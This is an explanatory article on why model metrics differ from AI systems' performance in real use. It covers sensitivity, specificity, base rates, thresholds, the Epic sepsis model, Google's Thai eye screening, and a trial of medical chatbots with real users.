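# Human factors and context of use in the evaluation of AI systems

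## What a model metric measures and what it leaves out

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system does its job. Most evaluations run a model on a fixed set of test inputs and score the outputs. People then use the system on other inputs, for their own purposes, in workplaces with their own rules, and the results can be better or worse than the test score suggests. Two older ideas from engineering and design help explain the difference. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with technology, and how to design technology accordingly. Context of use means the users, their goals, tasks and resources, and the environment in which they use a system.

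Suppose a hospital buys a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model classifies 945 of 1,000 test images correctly. In the hospital, its result reaches the patient's record two hours after the X-ray, and by then a doctor has looked at the image and started treatment. The model is as accurate as the test indicated, but its results arrive too late to help patients.

### The basic metrics

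The 945 correct answers are a model metric: a score that evaluators compute from a model's outputs on a fixed set of test inputs, with no user taking part. Say that 100 of the 1,000 images show a collapsed lung and that the model flags 90 of these. It also flags 45 of the 900 healthy images by mistake. The usual metrics follow from those counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (90 + 855) / 1,000 = 94.5%.
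- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model finds: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly leaves alone: 855 / 900 = 95%.

Accuracy alone can mislead. A model that never flagged anything would be right on 900 of these images, and so 90% accurate, but it would miss every collapsed lung.

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models on equal terms. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the share answered correctly. For free text, evaluators often count how many words the output shares with a reference answer, or have another language model grade it. According to *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), a study of a clinical language-model system, most benchmarks mainly target correctness, whereas in use a response must also fit the needs and constraints of the person who asked for it. *Reality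 Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, which are a system's immediate outputs, from the longer-term effects that follow when people use it. A benchmark can show how often a model summarises a text correctly, but it doesn't measure whether the summary is useful to its readers.

### Model, system and context of use

"Model" and "system" are often used interchangeably, and regulators have struggled to distinguish them. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.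 Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the distinction affected liability. The court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material, and found them at fault rather than the underlying model because parts of the app outside the model had elicited the output.

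A socio-technical system is wider still, since it includes a technology and the people, tasks, rules and organisation through which it has its effects. The idea comes from a study of a British coal mine by researchers at the Tavistock Institute after the Second World War. The mine's owner had brought in large new cutting machines that should have raised output per worker substantially, but the miners were unhappy and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. Chen and Metcalf recount in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* that the miners had been working in small, stable teams and were paid by the weight of coal they dug. The new machines needed many workers at once and broke up the teams. Anyone who had tested only the machine would have forecast a success. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth coined the term "socio-technical systems" in 1951, and the US standards institute NIST now describes AI systems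 in general as socio-technical.

The concept of context of use comes from office computing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined it in *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1998) as the users, tasks, equipment and surroundings of a product. The second edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), extends the concept to systems and services and defines it as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". "Environment" includes the organisation and its culture as well as the physical surroundings. ISO reviewed and confirmed this edition in 2023.

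The standard mainly concerns usability, which the 2018 text treats as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product. The same product can therefore have quite different usability in two places, and the 1998 edition already warned against applying a measurement to a context with different users, tasks or surroundings. ISO's measure of success, effectiveness, is the accuracy and completeness with which *users* achieve their goals, which differs from the accuracy of a model. The X-ray model is 94.5% accurate but adds nothing to effectiveness in ISO's sense.

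Human factors, also called ergonomics, became a formal discipline after the Second World War, according to IEEE's *Ergonomics*. *Ergonomics and human factors* (2015) credits Murrell with introducing the modern field in 1949. In August 2000, the International Ergonomics Association adopted its official definition, which FEES's *What is ergonomics?* reproduces and ISO's standard repeats almost unchanged. The definition covers both the science of how humans interact with the other elements of a system and the profession that designs for human well-being and overall system performance. People trained in this field have always regarded testing a machine without its operator as only part of their job.

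The human-AI configuration is the division of work between person and AI, including who sees what, in which order, and who decides. Human oversight is the task of watching, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong.

### Why tests of the model cannot settle the matter

In May 2026 a group at Oxford gave the point a formal shape. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

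B = f(M, S, C).

M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding that developers put around the model: its prompt instructions, memory, document access, interface and tools. C is the deployment context: who the users are, what field they work in and who oversees the result. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether a system behaves as people intend, but the reasoning applies equally to accuracy or safety.

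One example is a pair of clinical tools built on the same model. Deployment A passes a clinician's question straight to the model and returns the first response. Deployment B adds instructions to find out the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before recommending anything. When asked about a drug interaction, Deployment A answers immediately, while Deployment B points out what information is missing and waits for it before giving a recommendation. Because the weights are identical, the whole difference comes from S, which here is the instructions around the model.

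The conclusion follows from what statisticians call identifiability. A quantity is identifiable from some data if different values of the quantity would always produce different data. Deployments A and B contain the same model, so any test of the model alone gives the same result, e(M), for both. If some rule g could turn test results into deployed behaviour, g(e(M)) would have to equal both f(M, S_A, C) and f(M, S_B, C). Those two behaviours differ, so no such rule exists, however many tests are run on the model.

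This problem does not arise if the evaluator holds S and C fixed by testing the model in the exact arrangement people will use, or if S and C do not affect the behaviour in question. Vishwarupe and colleagues think that neither condition usually holds in practice.

The argument seems logically hard to dispute, but it establishes less than the title might suggest. It shows that B can't be inferred from M with certainty, but not how much S and C matter in a given case. M could still account for most of the variation between deployed systems. An appendix to the paper also goes too far in calling evidence from one level an "upper bound" on claims about the levels above it, because scaffolding can add to what a model does as well as take away from it. In the paper's own clinical example, deployment B handles the drug question more carefully than the bare model does.

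### What existing benchmarks score

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks to see whether they already cover what tests of the model leave out. They listed eight properties that matter when a person works with a system, including whether the system clears up vague requests, whether the user can steer how it reaches an answer, whether the output helps the user check it, and who has to correct misunderstandings. Two trained coders from outside the author team read each benchmark's documentation and scored it 0, 1 or 2 on each property, where 2 meant that the benchmark explicitly measures it. Any score above zero needed a supporting quotation.

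The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores, or 94%. Most of the scores are zeros, which makes chance agreement likely, so the paper reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = 0.87, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about half of the scores by chance. That is high for a judgement task, but kappa for clearing up vague requests was only 0.58 in the main set of eleven benchmarks.

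All 16 benchmarks scored zero on helping the user check the output. One coder wanted to give HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, a point for its explanation metrics. The other objected that those metrics serve researchers rather than users, and the final score followed this stricter reading. Only τ-bench, which tests AI agents that use tools under a company's policies, scored on user control over the process, and it received one point. TruthfulQA and IFEval, which test truthfulness and instruction-following, scored zero on everything, as one would expect from their design. The highest totals were 8 points out of a possible 16, for τ-bench and Common Ground, a collaborative puzzle benchmark.

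Realistic data made little difference. WildBench takes its 1,024 tasks from over a million logged conversations between real people and chatbots, but it scored only 2 out of 16. It grades one final response against a checklist, so the user has no role after supplying the question.

The audit is evidence about benchmarks, not models, since a model may be very good at helping people check its work even if no benchmark measures this. It uses benchmarks chosen for relevance and eight properties taken from research on human-computer interaction, and the paper acknowledges that a list from another tradition would produce a different audit. It also predates newer efforts such as *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), an open platform for testing AI's effects on people. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind reported a similar finding at a workshop recorded in the National Academies'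 *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), where she described an empirical review of evaluation practice which found that evaluations mostly examine the technical artefact in isolation.

A more awkward objection is that companies already monitor their deployed products through clicks, retention and completed tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that these figures show whether the product meets the company's goals. One could add to their reply the probably stronger point that a user who never checks a wrong answer may look like a satisfied one.

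### The same instructions, three different models

An audit cannot show that the missing measurements would have made any difference, so the Oxford group ran a small experiment. They gave three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, 15 requests on medical, legal and technical matters under each of four sets of background instructions, producing 180 transcripts in all. One set described a plain chatbot. The others told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its uncertainty and assumptions to make checking easier. Two raters scored the transcripts on the 0-to-2 scale without knowing which instructions the model had received, and when they disagreed, the lower score counted.

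Twelve of the 15 requests left out something the model would need to know. The average scores on these 12 requests for helping the user check the output were as follows.

| Background instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarify first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Plan and confirm | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Support checking | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

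The effect of instructions to support checking depended on the model. They raised Claude to the top of the scale on all twelve requests but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama did best with no special instructions, though the differences between its versions could be due to chance (p = 0.063). An evaluator would have ranked Llama first on this property when comparing the plain chatbots, but Claude first by a wide margin when comparing the versions with checking support.

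GPT-4o's score did not change when S varied, so S was irrelevant in its case and a test of the model alone would have been enough. But nobody could have known that without varying S. The result may also be less solid than the identical scores suggest. The paper illustrates its four conditions with a question about taking potassium alongside the blood-pressure drug lisinopril. In that example, GPT-4o, under the checking instructions, states its confidence, lists its assumptions and names a blood test to ask for. The paper labels the example as illustrative and separate from the scored transcripts, but the example suggests that the model can produce such support in some circumstances.

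The experiment shows less than its place in the paper implies. The raters scored all the transcripts, met to tighten their definitions and then scored them again, and the published agreement figures come from the second round. Only the background instructions varied. More importantly, no users took part. The raters judged whether a text contained aids to checking, but no one observed a person using them. By the earlier definition, the experiment is therefore itself a model metric, with S as a variable, and it provides no information about C. Claude also offered nearly as much checking support on requests that already contained every necessary detail (0.75, against 0.79 on the vague ones), and it is unknown whether real users would find that helpful or learn to skip it.

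### Measuring the size of the gap

Model metrics are still useful because they are inexpensive and repeatable. At the National Academies workshop, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, recommended benchmarks for quickly comparing a system with its earlier versions or with other models. But these metrics do not indicate how far the result in use will differ from the score, or in which direction.

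An AI system can score better or worse when people use it than when it is tested with a script. NIST (2025) used ISO's definition of context in the pilot of its ARIA programme, which tested chatbot applications both with scripted prompts and with people using them for everyday tasks. The pilot scored risk from 0 to 10, with higher scores worse. An application for avoiding spoilers about television series scored 2.29 with the script and 4.29 with people, while a meal planner scored 6.30 with the script and 2.80 with people. The scores with people include their questionnaire answers, which a script cannot supply, but the annotators' labels alone moved in the same directions. The meal planner's script may have been harder than everyday use, as one prompt requested hamburgers "the more raw, the better". These are example results from a pilot and give no general rate. The 28 deployment cases that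 Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected from education, healthcare, software and law in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* show that good scores and poor results do occur together, but not how often.

Measuring the gap requires three figures from the same set of cases: how well the model does alone, how well people do alone, and how well people do with the model. Suppose the X-ray model finds 90% of collapsed lungs, doctors find 80%, and doctors using the model find 82%. The uplift, the difference the AI makes to people's performance, is 2 percentage points, and doctors using the model still score 8 points below the model alone. Researchers have made this kind of comparison, for instance in a trial of chatbots that gave medical advice to the public.

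Mondal and Bhardwaj write uplift more generally as U = C_after − C_before, where C (different from the C above) is a list of measures of what a person can do, such as the quality of their decisions or how much of a skill they retain. What U measures depends on the baseline. If C_before is the person's unaided performance at the same moment, U measures immediate help. If C_before is their performance before they ever used the system, and C_after is what they can do later without it, U measures whether they have gained or lost ability. Mondal and Bhardwaj keep the measures separate for each group of users because an average can hide a group that does worse.

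A single figure for uplift would still not show why the 8 points were lost. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a user study, not yet carried out, that would help explain the loss. Each participant would work under all four sets of instructions. The researchers would record whether the result respected needs the participant had never stated, how many corrections the user and the system each made, whether the user's confidence matched the actual error rate, and whether the user could explain afterwards what the system had done. A hospital study would also record whether the answer arrived in time to act on. It would first check that the hospital's patients resemble the test cases, because a different mix of patients can change what a score means.

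## How the cases met in use change what a score means

One in ten images in the X-ray model's test set showed a collapsed lung. Suppose that only one in a hundred does in the hospital, and that the model still flags 90% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5% of those without one. Out of 10,000 hospital X-rays, it flags 90 of the 100 with a collapsed lung and 495 of the 9,900 without one. Fewer than one in six flags are correct in the hospital (90 of 585), compared with two in three in the test (90 of every 135). This drop doesn't show up in the model's accuracy, which rises slightly from 94.5% to 95%.

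### Predictive value and the base rate

The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of cases in which the condition is present. Among N cases, a test gives N × p × sensitivity true alerts and N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

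If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people, half of whom have the condition, it produces 450 true alerts and 50 false ones, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 90%. If only 1% have the condition, the same test produces 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, and its PPV falls to about 8%.

The same result is easier to work out with odds. An alert multiplies the odds of the condition by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 for this test. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. For 90% of alerts to be true at a base rate of 1%, the multiplier would have to be 891, which requires a specificity of 99.9% if sensitivity stays the same. Separately, people tend to miss a larger share of the problems they search for when those problems are rare.

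A test with a low PPV can still be useful. At the 1% base rate, a person without an alert has a 99.9% chance of being healthy, and checking twelve people with alerts to find one case may be well worth it if the check is cheap.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, after it had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. The researchers, several of them from Google, compared the system's output with specialists' grades on 4,537 randomly sampled photographs. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%, but only 3.7% of the readable photographs showed severe disease, so PPV was 50.7%, almost exactly what the formula predicts. The system graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate,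 which also leads to a referral, so the programme referred every patient in the sample who had severe disease.

### Choosing the threshold

Many models produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to decide how high the score must be before staff act on it. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) examines how this choice would affect screening at a German diabetes centre. Eye-screening software and an ophthalmologist each assessed the same 1,716 patients. One program, RetCAD, rates the severity of retinopathy from 0 to 5, and the study compared three thresholds on this scale for referring a patient to a specialist.

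| Refer patients who score above | Patients referred | Severe cases missed | Moderate or severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer's setting) | 369 | 13 | 80 |
| 1.02 | 564 | 8 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 766 | 2 | 15 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.02 adds 195 referrals and finds 45 more patients with moderate or severe disease, about one for every four extra referrals. Lowering it again to 0.1 adds 202 referrals and finds 20 more of these patients, about one for every ten. The researchers recommended 0.1 for their own patients. They chose the thresholds on the same people they tested them on, so the figures would probably be somewhat worse for new patients.

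The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.915 in all three rows. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every sick patient scores above every healthy one. AUC is a fair way to compare how well two models rank patients. But it covers all thresholds at once, including ones that no clinic would use, so it can't show how many patients a clinic will miss or refer at its chosen threshold. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, because it compares one sick patient with one healthy one at a time.

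The middle threshold in the table maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. This is a common choice, but it weights sensitivity and specificity equally, however rare the disease is and however harmful a miss would be.

A clinic can take those things into account if it is willing to assign a loss M to a missed case and a loss F to a needless check. For a patient whose probability of disease is q, skipping the check has an expected loss of q × M, and checking has an expected loss of (1 − q) × F. Checking is therefore better when q is above F / (F + M). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless check, the clinic should check everyone with a probability above 5%. This rule requires scores that staff can convert into probabilities and assumes they have time for one more check without neglecting another patient.

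### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Sepsis occurred in 843 of the flagged stays, a PPV of 12%.

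Many of the correct flags would have made little difference, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the sepsis patients the model identified had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one they might have treated sooner.

*Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, gives the figures from the developer, Epic, as 77–83% and calls the model "63% effective at detecting sepsis early". This confuses AUC, which was 63%, with sensitivity, which was 33%. Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that it defined sepsis by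 billing codes alone.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version from its launch at four health systems, over 227,091 patient visits. The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. To compare sites, the researchers used the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

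| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold | AUC | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than those in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Thresholds also didn't transfer between sites. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

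The table leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. In Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis patients. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the patients, although the PPV formula treats them as fixed. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), which should have raised PPV for the older patients. Their PPV was instead lower, at 13.7% against 22.9%, because specificity was 67.8% in the older group and 99.2% in the younger.

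Tuttle and colleagues mainly study how to count alerts. Validations often use one score per hospital stay, usually the highest. By that method, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave about six false alerts for each true one. But doctors see alerts as they arrive. When the researchers instead judged predictions throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

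Hospitals often mute repeat alerts because staff who get too many start to ignore them. In a simulation, muting alerts for eight hours after each one reduced AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. The researchers think that early false alarms silenced later, useful alerts. The lack of local tuning may explain some of these low figures. At the four tuned sites, Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon.

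### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's system detected retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses at 11 Thai clinics used it. The team visited the clinics regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview the nurses.

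The designers had set the system to reject photographs below a certain quality, because a guess from a poor image could be wrong. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Some nurses were frustrated because they could see no disease in the rejected photographs.

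The internet connection was another problem. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that uploading an image took 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had managed only ten screenings in the first two hours.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team responded by having eye specialists review rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. It also reports that nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. These observations, made by Google's own staff without a comparison group, are good evidence of how the problems arose, but they can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

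*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a later Thai study, measured accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine clinics. For sight-threatening disease, the system found 91.4% of cases and the specialists who reread the images found 84.8%, with nearly identical specificity. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some because of an unreadable image or poor eyesight. The study excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph at all.

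Yuan and Lee's 2022 commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, called several of the supposed practical benefits "implied but unproven", including the idea that patients given their results immediately are more likely to attend a referral. A trial in Rwanda has since supported that idea, with immediate AI-supported results raising attendance from 39.6% to 51.5% (*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 2026).

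Unreadable images remain a problem. In the Indian sample, Brant and colleagues found that the system rejected 20.9% of photographs as unreadable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1%. The system rejected 947 photographs, more than the 674 it classified as showing moderate or worse retinopathy.

How an evaluator counts patients without a result can greatly change the measured sensitivity. At the German centre, another program, IDx-DR, gave no result for a third of patients. Poschkamp and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90% among patients with a result, but 53% if those without one count as undetected. A clinic that instead sends everyone without a result to a specialist would miss only two severe cases, but would have to refer 900 of the 1,716 patients.

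### How much better test data can fix

Some of this is only distribution shift, meaning that the cases in use differ from the cases in the test, and better test data can fix it. Google could have tested its system on dark and blurred photographs from Thai clinics. A change in base rate may not even require new test data, because a hospital can put its own rate into the formula, provided sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Local testing also helps a buyer choose between products. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), the sensitivity of several algorithms in India ranged from 60% to 98%, and their specificity from 14% to 96%.

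But data can't settle how many needless referrals are worth one extra case found, or which answer is right when experts define the condition differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing doctors its scores. They checked the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. The definition common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. The one used for US hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and a higher AUC of 0.94, but a lower PPV at the threshold that maximised Youden's index (6.8% against 11.4%). A larger sample would make these figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which definition a hospital should use.

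A better test set would also not have fixed the slow internet in Thailand. Developers could have used it to predict how many photographs the system would reject, but not whether the patients could take another day off work.

The hardest problem to fix is that a model in use changes the data. Under the research definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a case that the model predicted correctly. Early treatment can also prevent the organ damage, so that a useful alert counts as a false one. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect may have inflated their accuracy figures. It was probably small at their sites, since sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and all four health systems already had alerts from the old version. This can also be called distribution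 shift, but no one can collect the shifted data before the model is in use. NIST therefore advises both local evaluation and continuous monitoring. Running the model silently, as in the study by Dutta and colleagues, keeps the data free of its influence, but only because nobody acts on the alerts.

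## Whether a model's ability reaches the person using it

A sepsis model takes its data straight from hospital records, whereas a chatbot relies on its user to describe the problem. The user then has to pick out the useful part of the reply and act on it. Even if a model can answer correctly, its user may therefore never get the correct answer, or may get it and not use it.

### A trial of medical chatbots

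Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

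Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one from that list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly.

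| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

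Averaged over the three models, the rate of identifying a relevant condition fell from 94.9% for the models alone to 68.6% in conversations with users, and then to under 34.5% in users' answers. More than a quarter of the models' success was lost in conversation, and about half or more of the remainder was lost between the conversation and the user's answer. Command R+ did worst alone but best in conversation, though the differences in conversation are within the margin of error.

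The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. The four groups did about equally well at judging the level of care, getting it right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The figures for conditions may overstate the gap between models and users. The scoring didn't penalise wrong conditions, so a model that listed several possibilities had more chances to be right than a participant, who named 1.33 on average. The level of care allows only one answer, and the gap there was smaller, with the models scoring 56.3% alone and participants using them scoring under 44.2%. The participants were also not ill, and earned £2.25 for taking part. A real patient would have more reason to persist, but might also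 be frightened or in pain.

### How the answers got lost

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked. In a conversation about gallstones, the user didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

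The models also made mistakes with the information they had. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two users of GPT-4o described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Only the user told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues treat the differing advice as an example of inconsistency, but the missing detail may explain much of the difference, and GPT-4o could have obtained it by asking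 how the headache began.

Even when a relevant condition came up, users often didn't choose it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

One user trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. But a user in a kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it to the right conclusion. Thirty conversations show that these failures happen, but are too few to show how common each one is.

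### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results across scenarios. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain.

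The other test replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o, instructed to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms, played the patient and consulted each of the three models. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Real people did worse on both measures. The simulated patients were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

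For each model, the researchers then fitted a line to predict real users' scores on a scenario from simulated users' scores. With a perfect simulator, the slope would be 1, so if simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users would too. The slopes for level of care were between 0.20 and 0.33. For conditions they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which means there was no relationship. The slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but their margins of error reached no higher than about 0.6.

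The simulation reproduced some of the loss, since 60.7% is far below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone. But it couldn't identify the scenarios that real people would find hard. This may be because the simulated patient always had the whole scenario in its instructions, while a person can forget or skip parts of it. The researchers used only one simulator and one set of instructions, so a better simulator might predict more. A developer would still have to compare the simulator with real users at least once before relying on it.

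### Newer models and better interfaces

One objection is that participants used the models between August and October 2024, and far stronger ones have since come out. Better medical knowledge alone could not have raised the figures for conditions by much, because Llama 3 already named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time. The figures for level of care had more room to improve. Newer models could also help by asking better questions and explaining more clearly which of several conditions is most likely.

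Later research suggests that tests can make newer models look worse than they are. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, suspected that the study's exam-like format had caused this result. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-like format and 70.1% when the models received everyday messages and could reply freely.

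In one asthma emergency, some models did much better when they could answer in their own words. GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter from A to D, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. But when the researchers removed the exam instructions from the earlier study's prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

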